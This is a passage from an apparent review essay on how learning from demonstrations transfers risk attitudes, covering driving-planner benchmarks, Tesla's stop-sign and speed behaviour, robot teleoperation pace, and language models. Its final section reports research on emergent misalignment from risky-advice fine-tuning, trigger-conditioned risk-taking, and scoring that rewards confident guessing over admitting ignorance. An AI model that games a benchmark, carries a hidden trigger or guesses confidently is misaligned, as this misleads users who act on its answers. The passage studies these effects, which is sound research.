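Their own results fit this description. UrbanDriver, which learned by imitation, scored 0.90 for how closely its intended path matched the human's, while the rule-based IDM scored 0.30. When the planners controlled a car among simulated traffic that reacted to them, IDM scored 0.76 and UrbanDriver 0.67. Conservatism is one possible explanation for IDM's higher score here, but small errors by an imitation planner can also lead to situations it never saw in training. The simulated traffic also followed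 a rule similar to IDM's, which may have given IDM an advantage.

The nuPlan score is far from conservative in one respect, because a planner that crashes loses at most the points for a single scene. Suppose a planner can safely cover 90% of the human's distance and score 0.969, or drive more boldly and score 1 unless it crashes. A planner trained to maximise its average score should take the bolder option whenever the chance of a crash is below 1 in 32. The risk-neutral driver at the merge, who counts a crash as 10,000 seconds, would accept a crash risk of at most 1 in 501.

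A later benchmark, which *NAVSIM* (2024) introduces, also uses real recordings but judges only a planner's next four seconds of driving. The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. The first version doesn't score speed limits, so after checks for collisions and for staying on the road, the score as a percentage is

(5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

with each term now out of 100. Human drivers score 94.8. According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), they get 100 for avoiding collisions, for staying on the road and for time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress:

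(5 × 100 + 5 × 87.5 + 2 × 99.9) / 12 = 94.8

Human drivers therefore lose points almost entirely for being slow. Unlike nuPlan, NAVSIM measures progress against a rule-based planner's estimate of how far the car could safely have gone. That planner has exact data on the surrounding traffic. A person who slows down in case a child runs out from behind a van loses points if no child appears. The perfect collision score is also weaker evidence of safe driving than it looks, because the other cars repeat their recorded movements, which the human driver had already avoided.

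The second version of NAVSIM, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), ignores a planner's rule violation if the human driver committed the same one in the same scene. This avoids penalising a planner for a sensible exception, such as crossing a line to get round a parked lorry. But a planner can also copy a demonstrator's bad habit without losing points in the scenes where the demonstrator showed it, so a high score doesn't rule out such habits.

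### Planners that learn without human demonstrations

Xiong and colleagues trained a planner without recordings of human driving. They used self-play, in which a single policy controls every car in a simulator and learns from the interactions. They rewarded the policy for reaching its destination, avoiding collisions, driving comfortably and obeying simple rules. It drove more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres in 96 hours on 16 chips. They then trained a second system to produce similar plans from camera images.

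This camera-based planner scores 95.5 on the first version of NAVSIM, above the human drivers' 94.8. Another planner trained without human demonstrations, DriveZero-Scale, scores 95.3. Of the planners trained with human demonstrations that Xiong and colleagues list, a version of DrivoR (*Driving on Registers*) scores highest, at 94.6.

The higher total doesn't mean that the new planners are safer than people. The planner from Xiong and colleagues scores only 92.2 for time to collision. Even if it had a perfect score for comfort and never failed a check, it could reach 95.5 only with a progress score of at least

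(12 × 95.5 − 5 × 92.2 − 2 × 100) / 5 = 97

| Driver | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DrivoR, with human demonstrations and simulated data | 96.9 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| Xiong and colleagues, without human demonstrations | 92.2 | at least 97 | 95.5 |

The camera-based planner outscores people because it drives further in the four seconds, even though it more often leaves too little time to avoid a collision. It was also trained to do well on what the benchmark measures, whereas the human drivers weren't trying to get a good score. For each scene, the researchers generated 16 possible plans, picked the one that did best on collisions, time to collision and progress, and trained the planner to reproduce it.

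Training without demonstrations has a clearer advantage in situations that human drivers rarely get into. In the hard test of NAVSIM's second version, many scenes start with the car in an unusual position. The planner trained without demonstrations scores 59.4 there, compared with 54.6 for the best planner trained with them. Xiong and colleagues trained a self-play system and an imitation system with the same camera images and computing power. In a separate test on realistic simulated roads, the self-play system scored 0.574 and the imitation system 0.206. Self-play involves many near misses and recoveries, so this difference probably comes more from skill than from risk attitude.

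Self-play also lets designers choose a risk attitude after training. In each simulated trip, every car received its own random weights for goals such as speed, comfort and avoiding collisions. The policy took these weights as input, so a single policy learned to drive with many different priorities. The weights aren't strictly risk attitudes, but designers can adjust them to make the car more or less cautious.

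Some tests penalise the caution that designers want. In the most extreme scenes of the realistic simulator, other vehicles sometimes drive into the car whatever it does. A program that accelerated straight ahead and never reacted to other traffic scored 0.227, better than the self-play system's 0.162. The self-play system scored lower partly because it waited for oncoming vehicles and so completed less of its route.

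Designers can also mix human recordings with artificial demonstrators. *SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) moved a simulated car off its recorded path and compared two ways to show a planner what to do next. One took a suitable path from the human recordings, which tended to produce cautious driving. The other used a rule-based planner with exact information about the scene, which drove less like a person and tried a wider range of manoeuvres. The rule-based demonstrations were more effective. But they came from PDM-Closed, the planner that the NAVSIM benchmark uses to judge progress, so some of the gain may come from learning the kind of driving the benchmark rewards.

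### Searching for safe options and choosing a human-like one

TreeIRL, Tomov and colleagues' planner, uses human data only to choose among options already found by Monte Carlo tree search. The search tries out sequences of braking and acceleration up to eight seconds ahead. Hand-written rewards penalise collisions, small gaps, harsh braking and deviation from the speed limit. After 400 rounds, the search passes the 100 most promising sequences to the next stage.

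The second part scores each candidate on how human-like it is. The researchers trained this part with IRL on 1,360 hours of human driving. In each training scene, they took the candidate closest to what the human did, leaving out candidates that would have caused a collision. They then adjusted the scores to raise that candidate's probability, using the same kind of formula that Singh and colleagues used for a driver's manoeuvres. On the road, the car follows the candidate with the highest score.

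TreeIRL's search considers only the most likely movement of each other road user and treats it as certain, so it ignores a 1-in-1,000 chance that the car ahead will brake hard. Its caution comes from fixed margins, such as a penalty for getting within two metres of the car ahead. Designers can increase such a margin without collecting new human data, but this doesn't make the search account for how likely and how bad each outcome is.

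Good candidates can still be unsafe. In 134 difficult simulated scenes where another car cut in, TreeIRL collided in 19%. The search alone collided in 31%. DriveIRL, which picks from a standard set of options, collided in 34%. DriveIRL-Safe collided in 16% but gave a less comfortable ride.

The researchers then tested four planners in real cars in Las Vegas, each with a safety driver who could take over.

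| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per report of driving too slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 1.43 | 5.85 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 87.9 | 6.76 | 2.84 |
| MCTS | 115.8 | 7.68 | none reported |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.89 | 134.2 |

TreeIRL drove over 12 times as far between takeovers as DriveIRL, and its safety driver never had to take over because of a car ahead or a car cutting in. The filter in DriveIRL-Safe prevented many takeovers but made the car drive too slowly more often. TreeIRL avoided most of that added slowness.

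TreeIRL and MCTS had only about 15 takeovers each. A takeover also partly reflects the safety driver's own risk attitude. When the researchers replayed the incidents in simulation, a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. The planners controlled only speed along a lane, so the test did not measure when TreeIRL would change lanes or merge.

It is also unclear whether choosing the most human-like option makes the car speed as human drivers do. In the 7,051 simulated scenes, TreeIRL scored lower for speeding than the search alone, 0.20 compared with 0.28. But in a more detailed simulation of difficult scenes, it spent 5.0 seconds of each 30-second run above the limit, compared with 3.8 for the search alone.

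### Stop signs and speed limits in Tesla's cars

Tesla trains its driving system largely on recordings of people driving its cars. In 2023, it said that only about 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop at stop signs, and that it had specially trained its system to do so. If that figure is right, a system that simply copied these drivers would stop completely at about 1 sign in 200.

Reweighting can help here because a few drivers do stop fully. For full stops to make up half of the training examples at stop signs, engineers would have to give each one 199 times the weight of a rolling stop. The 0.5% share of full stops is Tesla's own figure, and it depends on how slowly a car has to be moving to count as stopped. Traffic law sets the target, so the designers didn't have to judge whether the drivers' habit was reasonable.

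Earlier, in 2022, Tesla recalled cars whose software could roll through a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph if every road at the junction had one and the car detected no other road users nearby. Tesla's engineers had deliberately designed this as a feature, so the recall is not evidence that the system picked up a risky habit from recordings.

A second recall, in February 2023, covered several faults, including failing to stop completely at stop signs and responding too little to changes in the speed limit. The recall came before Tesla moved most of the system's driving decisions to a network trained on recordings, so it isn't good evidence of imitation either. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into reports that Tesla's system had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. Careful drivers rarely do either, so a failure to perceive or understand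 the road is at least as plausible a cause as imitation.

Belgian tests in July 2026 raised the same problem with speed limits. When Tesla's system was speeding in 30 km/h zones, it averaged 44 km/h, which more than doubles the braking distance. The system may have learned to speed from human drivers, but it also misread some of the limits. If it read a 30 km/h limit as 50, driving at 44 would not show a willingness to take risks.

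Tesla replied that its cars match the surrounding traffic. That would mean the speeding is deliberate and that nearby drivers set the cars' risk attitude, even though pedestrians in a 30 km/h zone might prefer a different one.

Further tests could help separate these explanations. If the system speeds only when it displays the wrong limit, the problem is perception. If it displays the right limit and speeds only among faster cars, that fits Tesla's account. If it displays the right limit and speeds on an empty street, neither explanation is enough, and imitation becomes more likely. Testers would still have to rule out a setting that deliberately allows the car to exceed the limit.

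## Evidence from robots

Robots that learn from people often learn to be slow rather than reckless, because people tend to move a remote-controlled robot more slowly than the task requires. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue et al., 2025) notes that researchers commonly play videos of their robots at 2 to 10 times normal speed.

An operator typically watches the robot through a camera or headset and moves its hand with a virtual-reality controller, a smartphone or a second robot arm. Guo and colleagues observed that even people with over 100 hours of practice couldn't work as fluently this way as with their own hands. Objects block their view, they can't feel what the robot touches, the robot's arm moves differently from theirs, and the equipment adds a delay.

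In many simulated experiments, the information gap is reversed because the trained policy receives the exact position of every object, while the operator had only a video. Going slowly may therefore be the right choice for the operator but not for the robot.

*Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) reports that operators in one widely used set of simulated tasks used between a third and two thirds of the movement that the robot's controller allowed at each step. A policy trained by computer on the same tasks used nearly all of it. The operators' slowness looks more like a limit of remote control, or a habit, than caution about contact. We would expect operators who were afraid of knocking something over to slow down most near the object, but their speed far from the object was only 0.88 to 1.33 times their speed near it.

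### Operators with different experience

The recordings come from robomimic, a benchmark for studying how robots learn from people. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. Six people steered simulated robot arms with smartphones while watching a video stream. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each person recorded 50 demonstrations of each of three single-arm tasks.

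The researchers trained two policies on each pair's 100 demonstrations, one with ordinary behaviour cloning and one that also had a memory of recent steps (20 steps per second). The table shows their success rates at moving a drink can into a bin and at fitting a square nut over a rod, which takes more precision.

| Task and operators | Average length of demonstration | Cloning | Cloning with memory |
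|---|---|---|---|
| Can, experienced | 143 steps | 83.3% | 99.3% |
| Can, adequate | 181 steps | 72.0% | 95.3% |
| Can, inexperienced | 304 steps | 56.7% | 92.0% |
| Nut, experienced | 185 steps | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Nut, adequate | 265 steps | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Nut, inexperienced | 357 steps | 22.0% | 39.3% |

Memory nearly closed the gap between the groups on the can task but not on the nut task. All the figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tested each policy many times during training and reported its best result.

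Demonstrations from weaker operators could still be useful. Adding the inexperienced pair's recordings to the experienced pair's raised the success rate on the nut task from 66.0% to 73.3% for the policy with memory, but lowered it from 58.7% to 46.7% for ordinary cloning.

### Scoring the demonstrators

Large collections of recordings rarely come with a note of who was good. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, developed a method called ILEED that needs to know only who made each recording. It assumes that everyone is trying to follow the same good policy π, and it gives each demonstrator an expertise ρ between 0 and 1. When there are N possible actions, the demonstrator takes action a in situation s with probability

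ρ × π(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / N

Someone with ρ = 1 follows π exactly, and someone with ρ = 0 acts at random. For continuous movements, a lower ρ means the person's movements scatter more widely around those of π. ILEED adjusts π and all the values of ρ together to maximize the probability of the recordings, which reduces the influence of erratic demonstrators.

The expertise estimates can track real skill. When Beliaev and colleagues divided online chess players into five groups by rating, estimated expertise rose with each higher-rated group, from 0.9207 to 0.9329. On robomimic's nut task, cloning with memory succeeded 39.3% of the time with the inexperienced operators' data and 66.0% with the experienced operators' data. ILEED raised those rates to 46.7% and 72.7%. But with data from all six operators, where expertise varied most, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time.

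ILEED can also misclassify an unusual risk attitude as a lack of expertise. Suppose seven drivers always wait at a certain gap in traffic and three always merge. The best fit is a policy that always waits, with ρ close to 1 for the seven and close to 0 for the three. ILEED would treat the three as choosing at random, even if they were the most skilled drivers and were right to merge. If seven merged and three waited, it would treat the cautious drivers as choosing at random instead. Beliaev and colleagues leave non-random forms of suboptimal behaviour to future work.

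Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning to Discern* that estimating expertise without outside judgement of quality is ill-posed. Their method starts with some demonstrations labelled good, okay or bad. It cuts each one into short segments, records how far through the task each segment comes, and trains a network to score segments from better demonstrations higher. It then scores new demonstrations and keeps those with the largest share of good segments.

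They labelled half of robomimic's 300 demonstrations of the nut task and used the method to select from the other half. When both halves came from the same six operators, a policy trained on the best labelled demonstrations and the selected ones succeeded 66% of the time, the same rate as with a perfect selection. The success rate was 54% when selecting with ILEED and 44% when selecting at random.

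The harder test used three operators for the labelled half and the other three for the rest. Of the 50 demonstrations the method chose, 39 came from the experienced operator, compared with 18 in a random selection. The policy succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 46% for a perfect selection and 20% for a random one. On a real robot stacking cubes, the method raised the success rate from 50% to 80%, but over only 10 trials.

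### Slow because careful, or slow because clumsy

An operator who moves slowly and never fumbles can take as long as one who moves briskly, misses the first grasp and tries again. Mandlekar and colleagues use the length of a demonstration as a proxy for its quality, which would rate these two operators equally. The network in *Learning to Discern* may have a similar bias. Its labels for robomimic reflect the operators' experience, and the experienced operators were also faster, so the network could learn to score faster demonstrations higher. But it does seem to detect some real mistakes. On the stacking task, it gave low scores to segments where the robot jittered or waved about, which suggest poor control rather than care.

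An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how much the pace of demonstrations alone can matter. On the can task, a policy trained on operators of mixed skill succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 92% for a policy trained on one proficient operator. The researchers then sped up both sets of demonstrations by merging small consecutive movements into larger ones, which left the path almost unchanged. The success rates rose to 80% and 96%, narrowing the gap from 37 percentage points to 16.

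More than half of the apparent difference in quality therefore disappeared when the pace changed. The comparison isn't perfect, because the mixed set also contained more varied styles. But a designer who discarded the slower operators' demonstrations could lose useful ones that only needed speeding up. Li and colleagues note that the policy trained on the mixed set tended to stall. An operator may pause out of caution or indecision, and a robot that copies the pause will stop in either case.

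Outcomes can't show which it was here, although they did for the radiologists. Robomimic's demonstrations of the nut task all end with the nut on the rod, so they don't show how often each operator would fail. A careful operator might take twice as long as a hasty one and drop the nut a tenth as often, but the recordings would show only the extra time.

### Running faster than the demonstrations

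Some engineers keep the operator's path and change the speed. Guo and colleagues first train a policy on the original recordings and draw many possible actions from it at each moment. Where the actions are nearly identical, as when the gripper closes on an object, they treat the movement as delicate and speed it up less than where the actions vary widely, as when the arm crosses empty space. They then train a new policy on the faster recordings.

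They tested the method on two simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The table shows success rates and the average number of steps in a successful run.

| Training data | Passing a cube between hands | Inserting one part into another |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 72%, 291 steps | 21%, 452 steps |
| Everything twice as fast | 80%, 167 steps | 27%, 242 steps |
| Everything three times as fast | 47%, 126 steps | 7%, 163 steps |
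| Speed varied by Guo and colleagues' method | 81%, 121 steps | 30%, 151 steps |

Doubling the speed throughout made the robot more reliable. Guo and colleagues suggest that a shorter task gives the policy fewer decisions in which errors can compound. Tripling the speed caused many more failures, but varying the speed made runs at least as short without the increase in failures.

Being slow can cause failures. In another test, a real robot had to pick up and scan bags on a conveyor belt moving twice as fast as in the demonstrations. One policy trained at the original speed succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts, and its faster version succeeded in 27. At the normal belt speed, the faster version did slightly worse, with 25 successes compared with the original policy's 28.

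Slowing down isn't always safe for a learner either. In the parcel experiment by Enwerem and colleagues, the learner matched its expert's 100% success rate at normal speed. At half speed, it succeeded 16 percentage points less often than the expert, or at most 84% of the time.

*SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the robot's speed during a task. It slows the robot down when the gripper is about to open or close or the path becomes complicated, and speeds it up elsewhere. It also uses a more accurate controller and plans around computing delays. Across seven tasks on real robots, it succeeded in 48 of 70 runs, compared with 34 of 70 for a policy that always ran at the higher speed. Typical failures at high speed included grasping two cups at once, knocking over other cups and dropping fruit. The researchers didn't run the real robots at normal speed, so it isn't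 clear how many of the failures came from hurrying.

Their simulations do include normal speed:

| Method | Can: success and time | Nut: success and time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 97%, 5.52 seconds | 83%, 7.56 seconds |
| Always fast | 87%, 2.34 seconds | 55%, 3.42 seconds |
| SAIL | 92%, 1.81 seconds | 86%, 6.41 seconds |

On the can task, SAIL saves 3.71 seconds per run but fails 5 percentage points more often. If failed runs take as long as successful ones, a risk-neutral designer should accept this trade only when a failure does less harm than a delay of 3.71 / 0.05 = 74 seconds. A can that lands in the wrong place may do less harm than that. But the researchers saw the simulated robot throw cans out of its workspace, and a person might need more than 74 seconds to fetch one. On the nut task, SAIL saves little time because most of the work requires precision.

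Li and colleagues trace many failures at high speed to a mechanical limit. In robomimic, the controller can move the robot's hand at most 5 cm along each axis per step. Suppose an operator moves it 3 cm in each of two steps. At double speed, the robot receives a command to move 6 cm in one step but moves only 5 cm, so the next situation differs from the one in the training data. When the researchers doubled the speed of the can demonstrations, 60% of the commands exceeded the limit and the policy's success rate was 60%. At triple speed, 72% of the commands exceeded it and the success rate was 1%.

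Their own method merges consecutive movements only when the robot can carry out the merged movement. On the can task, merging up to two movements at a time raised the success rate from 92% to 96% and shortened a successful run from 110 to 92 steps. On a harder task, hanging a tool on a frame, it raised the success rate from 16% to 24% and shortened the run from 536 to 339 steps. Doubling the speed throughout that task reduced the success rate to about zero.

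Li and colleagues also dispute how Guo and colleagues choose what to speed up. In Li's tests, the moments with the most varied actions were often those when the arm was already moving quickly, and speeding these up did more harm than speeding up the rest. Both findings could be right for different robots, since an arm that starts well below its limit has more room to accelerate. Li and colleagues worked only in simulation and tested their own simplified versions of the rival methods. Their method also failed to help a larger model that worked from camera images. That model's success rate fell from 87% to 71% when it ran faster.

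A robot can also learn the right pace separately from the movements. *SpeedTuning* (2026) describes a system that learns movements by imitation and uses a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, to set their speed by balancing time against success. This keeps the operator's skill and lets the designer choose how much a failure should count. *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) instead describes a system that learns when to speed up from runs in which people adjusted the robot's pace. The pace could then depend on an observer's judgement instead of the operator's handicap, but it would also reflect the observer's attitude to risk.

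### Working with people who avoid risk

A robot may need to model a person's risk attitude without adopting it. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) studied robots that predict what a human partner will do. Many people prefer a sure $100 to an 80% chance of $130, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. A robot that models its partner as maximising the average payoff will predict that the partner takes the gamble. The researchers instead gave robots a model of the partner based on prospect theory.

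In one task, a person stacked cups with a robot and could choose between an efficient but unstable tower and a slower, stable one. The risk-aware model predicted people's choices more accurately, and the researchers report that this made the collaboration safer and more efficient. The robot needs these predictions to stay out of its partner's way, but it can still use a different risk attitude when it decides how to move its own arm.

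### Learning from where people don't go

Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, do use human caution to guide the robot's own movements. They filmed one person carrying objects around other objects on a table, in seven videos of between 30 seconds and two minutes. For each pair of objects, a computer measured how close together the person let them come. The researchers then scored how acceptable a distance d is with, in simplified form,

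v(d) = P(distance below d | safe) × P(safe)

The first factor comes from the videos, which contain only safe movements. The second comes from a language model, which rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). Risk falls as v rises.

Suppose the person spends 10% of the time within 30 cm of a laptop while carrying a cup, and the language model's rating gives a P(safe) of 0.5. Then v at 30 cm is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. For a book, the person might spend 40% of the time within 30 cm, with a P(safe) of 1, so v is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. A robot that requires v to be at least 0.1 will keep more than 30 cm from the laptop but can pass closer to the book. The robot tests used this threshold, and a designer who wanted more caution could raise it.

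In 16 robot experiments, fourteen people compared the resulting paths with those of a human operator and two imitation policies. The risk map's path came first for safety in 134 of 224 rankings, the human's in 62, and each imitation policy's in fewer than 15. But the imitation policies had learned from only about 30 demonstrations, and the raters judged how risky the paths looked, not whether the extra distance was worth the time, so their rankings don't show that the robot chose the right level of caution.

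A person may keep a cup far from a laptop because a spill is likely, because it would be expensive, because their hand is unsteady or because they dislike risk. The map combines these causes into one score, so a robot with a steadier grip could keep a distance that only the person needed. With a single demonstrator, there is also no other person's behaviour to compare.

### Instructions about caution

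None of the robot recordings in these studies includes a measure of the operators' attitude to risk. Robomimic identifies the operators and grades their experience, but doesn't record how careful they were trying to be. Chen and colleagues told their demonstrator to move in a "natural, non-risky way", so we at least know what kind of behaviour the videos were meant to show. But they never varied the instruction, so an analyst can't tell what difference it made.

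Liu and colleagues asked fluent operators of a two-armed robot to slow down near contact, and the robot trained on their demonstrations had a higher success rate. But the operators also practised recovering from off-centre approaches, so the improvement may have come from those examples rather than from the slower pace.

A more useful dataset would record each operator doing the same task under two instructions, one to finish quickly and one to avoid dropping anything, and would include the failed attempts. If an operator took longer under the second instruction but failed less often, the extra time would be a sign of caution. An operator who was slow and failed often under both instructions would more likely lack skill or be struggling with the remote control. Researchers could then check whether quality scores such as ILEED's were lower for the careful demonstrations.

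## Language models trained on risky or confident examples

Language models learn from demonstrations too. Developers first train a model to predict human text, then often fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of example questions and answers. The examples can show a level of risk-taking or confidence that the model should not have.

### Choices that never mention risk

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to consistently pick either the risky or the safe option, for example when choosing between a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller guaranteed one. The examples never labelled an option as risky. Models trained to gamble later described themselves as risk-seeking.

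Two other teams repeated the experiment on smaller models. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained some copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B to take risks and others to play safe. The risk-trained copies identified themselves as risky and the others as safe, so the answers depend on what the fine-tuning teaches. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B on risky choices and asked it questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" They classed all of its test answers as self-aware. When they instead applied the internal change that had made another model aware of writing insecure code, only 10–11% of the answers to the risk questions counted as self-aware.

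The model may not need to know anything about itself to give these answers. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that fine-tuning had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity. In the safe copies, the words that best matched this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". If the model already has a representation of caution that influences many of its outputs, strengthening it would change both the model's choices and the word it uses to describe itself. The team also trained copies to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. These copies almost always chose correctly, but they were worse than the original model at reporting that they had a trigger.

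A model's answers about its risk attitude can also differ from its behavior. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added vectors to four open models, then gave them personality questionnaires and two gambling games. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but did not reliably change gambling behavior in any of 40 tests. Vectors built from a model's own choices changed gambling behavior in all 16 tests, but only weakly affected the questionnaire answers.

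That last result seems to conflict with Betley's, where learning from choices did change the self-descriptions. Different questions may explain this, since the questionnaires covered personality and everyday dangers, while Bozoukov and colleagues asked directly about risk and lotteries. Either way, developers checking whether a model has copied a risk attitude should test its choices as well as ask it to describe its attitude.

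### Risky advice and bad advice

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, released datasets of risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice for studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts to behave badly on unrelated ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes 6,000 pairs of examples of risky financial advice. The answers recommend investing emergency savings in volatile assets, borrowing to speculate, or putting most of one's savings into a few high-risk opportunities. Each question has a plain version and a version in which the user claims to be willing to take significant risks, and both get risky advice.

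Such advice can be bad whatever one's attitude to risk. Suppose a user has saved 3,000 for an urgent repair, and an investment would turn this into 3,700 or 2,600 with equal probability. The average is 3,150, but a user left with 2,600 would need a loan that costs them 600. Including that cost lowers the average to (3,700 + 2,600 − 600) / 2 = 2,850, so even a risk-neutral adviser would recommend keeping the cash. A model trained to recommend the investment may learn to favour gambles, to ignore what users need, or both.

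Results from other subjects suggest that a taste for risk isn't necessary for the wider misbehaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight areas: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Each area made the model misbehave on unrelated questions to a similar degree, and subtle errors caused slightly more misbehaviour than obvious ones. If a taste for risk were the cause, we would expect wrong answers about money to cause much more misbehaviour than wrong answers about mathematics. However, the financial answers were incorrect rather than deliberately risky, so the experiment doesn't rule out an additional effect of risk.

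Measuring how far the damage spreads also takes care, because a bolder model would answer some supposedly unrelated questions differently. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a stricter test that puts eight examples of risky financial or sports advice in the prompt instead of training on them. The researchers started with 64 general questions and removed every one connected with finance, physical danger, medical safety, illegal acts or vulnerable people, which left 35. Boldness alone would not easily explain harmful answers to those 35.

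A more direct comparison would use three copies of one model. The first would learn from risky lottery choices, the second from risky financial advice, and the third from advice that is equally bad but too cautious, such as keeping a young person's pension in cash for forty years. If the second and third copies misbehaved on unrelated questions and the first did not, bad advice would be the likely cause.

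### Confidence copied from well-informed writers

A model can also learn to answer boldly by imitating people who weren't taking any risk. Leo Gao argues in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that a model trained to imitate people who know more than it does will be overconfident. People who know a fact state it without checking, and the model learns to state such facts the same way, even when it doesn't know them.

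As with the unlocked doors, the learner imitates an average over everything the expert might know. Gao points out that this amounts to guessing the missing facts at random, weighted by how likely each possibility is, and then writing as though the guess were known to be true.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 short biographies, each with a date of birth that the writer looked up, and the model remembers 300 of the dates. If it imitates the writers' style, it will give a date for all 1,000 people. The other 700 dates will be guesses, and only about two of them will be right. Readers can't tell from the model's output which dates it remembered.

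The same thing can happen when the model has all the information but is worse than the person at using it. In Gao's example, a person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a model that copies them will use one too rarely if its own arithmetic is worse. A model that knows more than the person will gather information it doesn't need. Gao considers this less dangerous, although it wastes resources and could make us underestimate the model.

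In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) estimate how many errors to expect from a language model after the first stage of training, even if the training text contains no mistakes. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

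### Scoring that rewards guessing

Gao expects reinforcement learning to push models towards the right level of confidence, because an overconfident agent should earn less reward. Whether it does earn less depends on how the reward treats wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so admitting ignorance never scores better than guessing. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

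They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability c of being right, its expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero when c × (1 − t) > (1 − c) × t, which simplifies to c > t. Answering therefore raises the model's expected score only when its confidence, c, exceeds the threshold, t.

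| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 |

For the merging driver, a crash is 500 times as bad as a successful merge is good. Setting t/(1 − t) to 500 gives t = 500/501, which matches the risk-neutral driver's limit of a 1-in-501 chance of a crash.

Even the most cautious test-taker should guess when a wrong answer carries no penalty, so a model that guesses on an ordinary test isn't necessarily risk-seeking. The habit becomes a problem when the model also guesses for users who may act on a wrong answer. A similar problem arises when a system copies the risks taken by an insured driver who doesn't pay the full cost of a crash.

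Copied confidence and right-or-wrong scoring can also reinforce each other. Imitation can teach a model to give a date whether or not it remembers one, and the scoring then does nothing to discourage this. Developers could correct the copied confidence by adding examples in which the answer is "I don't know" whenever the model itself lacks the fact, but they would have to change the scoring to remove the incentive to guess.

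### Measuring how often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67% at maximum effort. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is less accurate but scores slightly higher overall, 44 to 43, so it must have lost fewer points for wrong guesses.

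A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that knew only 50 of 1,000 answers and declined nearly all the rest would have a rate close to zero, but would be of little use.

We also can't tell from the rates why a model guesses. One model might estimate accurately how likely it is to be right and answer whenever it is at least 10% sure. Another might have the same rate because it answers only when it is at least 75% sure but greatly overestimates how sure it should be. The tested models have also been through every stage of training, and their developers used different text, examples and rewards. A difference between two models' rates could come from any of these, or from a developer's decision that users prefer an attempt to a refusal.

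To separate the causes, researchers would have to test one model before and after each stage, or train copies that differ only in how they are scored. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) takes the second approach. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer, so a λ of 3 sets the confidence threshold for answering at 75%. On logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions, different values of λ produced models with different levels of caution. Scoring can therefore control how much a model guesses, but this doesn't prove that scoring caused the guessing in today's leading models.

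The same paper reports that leading models of the time barely responded to penalties stated in the prompt. Kalai's proposal depends on models adjusting to a stated threshold, so developers may have to train them to do this. Models trained for a single λ also did better than one model trained to handle several.

### How later training changes risk attitudes

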